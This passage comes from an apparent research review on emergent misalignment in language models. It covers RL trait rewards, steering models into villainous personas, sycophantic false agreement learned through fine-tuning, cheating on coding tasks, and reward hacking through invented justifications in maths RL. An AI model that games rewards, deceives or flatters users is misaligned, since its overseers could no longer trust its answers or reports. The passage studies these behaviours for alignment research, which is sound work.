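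The effect of the system prompt about code fits this view, since a small cue brought the misalignment back. But a cue could equally bring out a character that training had strengthened, so the result doesn't rule out the inference explanation. Researchers could test between the two explanations by asking the model to rate the intent behind each question before and after fine-tuning. If it gave harmful answers mostly to questions whose intent it had begun to misread, that would support Wyse and colleagues. If harmful answers were just as common on questions it still rated as harmless, a change in character would be more likely.

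This view also gives little reason to expect the same effect from maths RLVR. The explanation depends on a clear increase in instruction following, which neither Fu and colleagues nor Huan and colleagues found, although they didn't test whether their models misread a user's intent.

### Rewarding good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour can also spread. They replaced 5% of a standard RL data mix with synthetic conversations about realistic dilemmas, and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. For comparison, they trained a baseline model on the standard mix alone, with the same amount of computation.

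The model trained with the trait rewards did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

Training on health conversations alone also improved results in other areas. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400, compared with the baseline's 0.136. On a general test of misalignment, it scored 0.877, compared with 0.840, a difference that could be due to chance.

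To test whether the conversations or the reward caused the change, the researchers kept the same conversation prompts but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. In this comparison, the change in character therefore depended on which behaviour the researchers rewarded.

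Greater caution explains only part of the result. Refusals on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% for the baseline to 23.9% with trait rewards, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. On the prompts that both models answered, the model with trait rewards still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The trait rewards also changed how the model responded to prompts that gave it a character to play. A prompt for a harmful medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations by 0.251, but the score of the model trained with trait rewards by only 0.119. A prompt for a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about the same amount. Training can therefore make a model less sensitive to prompts for harmful characters without making it less sensitive to prompts for helpful ones. This complicates any explanation based on a general change in instruction following.

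These results show that RL can improve behaviour well outside its training prompts, but they fit both explanations. Rewarding honesty in health advice could strengthen a general character, or it could change weights that also help produce honest answers about code. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between alignment evaluations was only about 0.11, so a single good character would explain little of the variation. Because the baseline also received standard RL, the comparison can't show how standard RL changed the starting model.

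### Where the traits may come from

The inference explanation assumes that models learned about different kinds of author in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kinds of text models might have learned this from. They used SFT on subtly harmful advice to make four open models misaligned, then used sparse autoencoders to find components that had become more active. Steering the original models with some of these components was enough to cause misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one component produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

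Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each component. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and control, and mocking opinion pieces. The models' pretraining data aren't public, so these documents come from a similar open collection. The ranking also shows only a correlation between a component and a type of text, so it can't identify the examples that created the component or the fine-tuning examples that strengthened it.

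Training Gemma 3 on cleaned-up versions of the documents had little coherent effect, with 4.6% of its answers misaligned and 32.1% incoherent. Another model used the same documents as inspiration to write new questions and answers. SFT on those raised misalignment to 10.4%, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. Synthetic answers based on random documents led to 4.0% misalignment, so the content mattered as well as the format.

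Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. This would narrow the inference explanation, because villainous text would be evidence about the assistant only when it appears as a reply to a user, and not when a villain says it on a web page. The comparison is uncertain, though, because of the incoherence after training on human-written text. In RLVR, the training answers are already the model's own replies, so a trait that the reward favours would not have to carry over from another format.

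### Style and values

A change of style affects how a model expresses an answer, such as its language, length or warmth, while a change of values affects what it does when, for example, telling the truth would disappoint the user. The two can look alike. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 towards a villainous character, it proposed cruel plans in cynical language, but sometimes added that they were hypothetical. A judge that reacts to tone could mistake such a performance for a change of values.

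Fine-tuning on correct maths answers can change a model's style in other conversations. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, without changing whether the answers were right. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary chat. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English at test time but still often used capitals. Nothing in this experiment suggests that the model's values changed.

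Another SFT experiment studied behaviour closer to values. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on problems about greatest common divisors, in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model praised and confirmed it. Afterwards, the model also tended to confirm wrong answers. Most training prompts that told the model to praise the user made it praise less after training but did not reduce its false agreement. Most prompts that told the model the user was correct did reduce it. Praise and false agreement were therefore at least partly separate habits, although the model had learned both from the same examples.

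### How much of this applies to ordinary maths RL?

Ordinary maths RLVR rewards correct answers, which kind and malicious authors are about equally likely to give. The inference explanation therefore predicts little change in malice, but it allows a shift towards other traits that go with correct answers, such as patience or a formal manner. The by-product explanation allows any sort of drift and doesn't predict whether it will be good or bad.

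The evidence suggests that values change only slightly, if at all, but little of it comes from training on maths. Golechha and colleagues' control model drifted slightly towards misalignment during coding RL without shortcuts, while Wang and colleagues' strictly graded coding model showed no broad misalignment. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jørgenvåg and colleagues on misalignment from RL with seemingly harmless rewards, so training may cause misalignment even when it teaches no obvious bad lesson.

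Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that RLVR usually gives a lucky guess with an invented justification the same reward as sound reasoning. If invented justifications earned many of the rewards, the training would contain evidence of dishonesty after all, and under the inference explanation, we would expect some dishonesty to spread to other tasks. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same maths problems, one with a checker that reads only the final answer and the other with a checker that also rejects invented steps, then comparing how honest the two models are on unrelated questions.

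Chance is another reason similar training can have different effects. In the Countdown experiments of Feng and colleagues, runs of the same recipe ended with very different rates of admitting failure. The problems and the reward rule were the same, so the subject matter and what the data implied about an author can't explain the difference. In on-policy training, small differences in the first answers a model samples affect which answers it writes next, and so which habits later rewards can strengthen.
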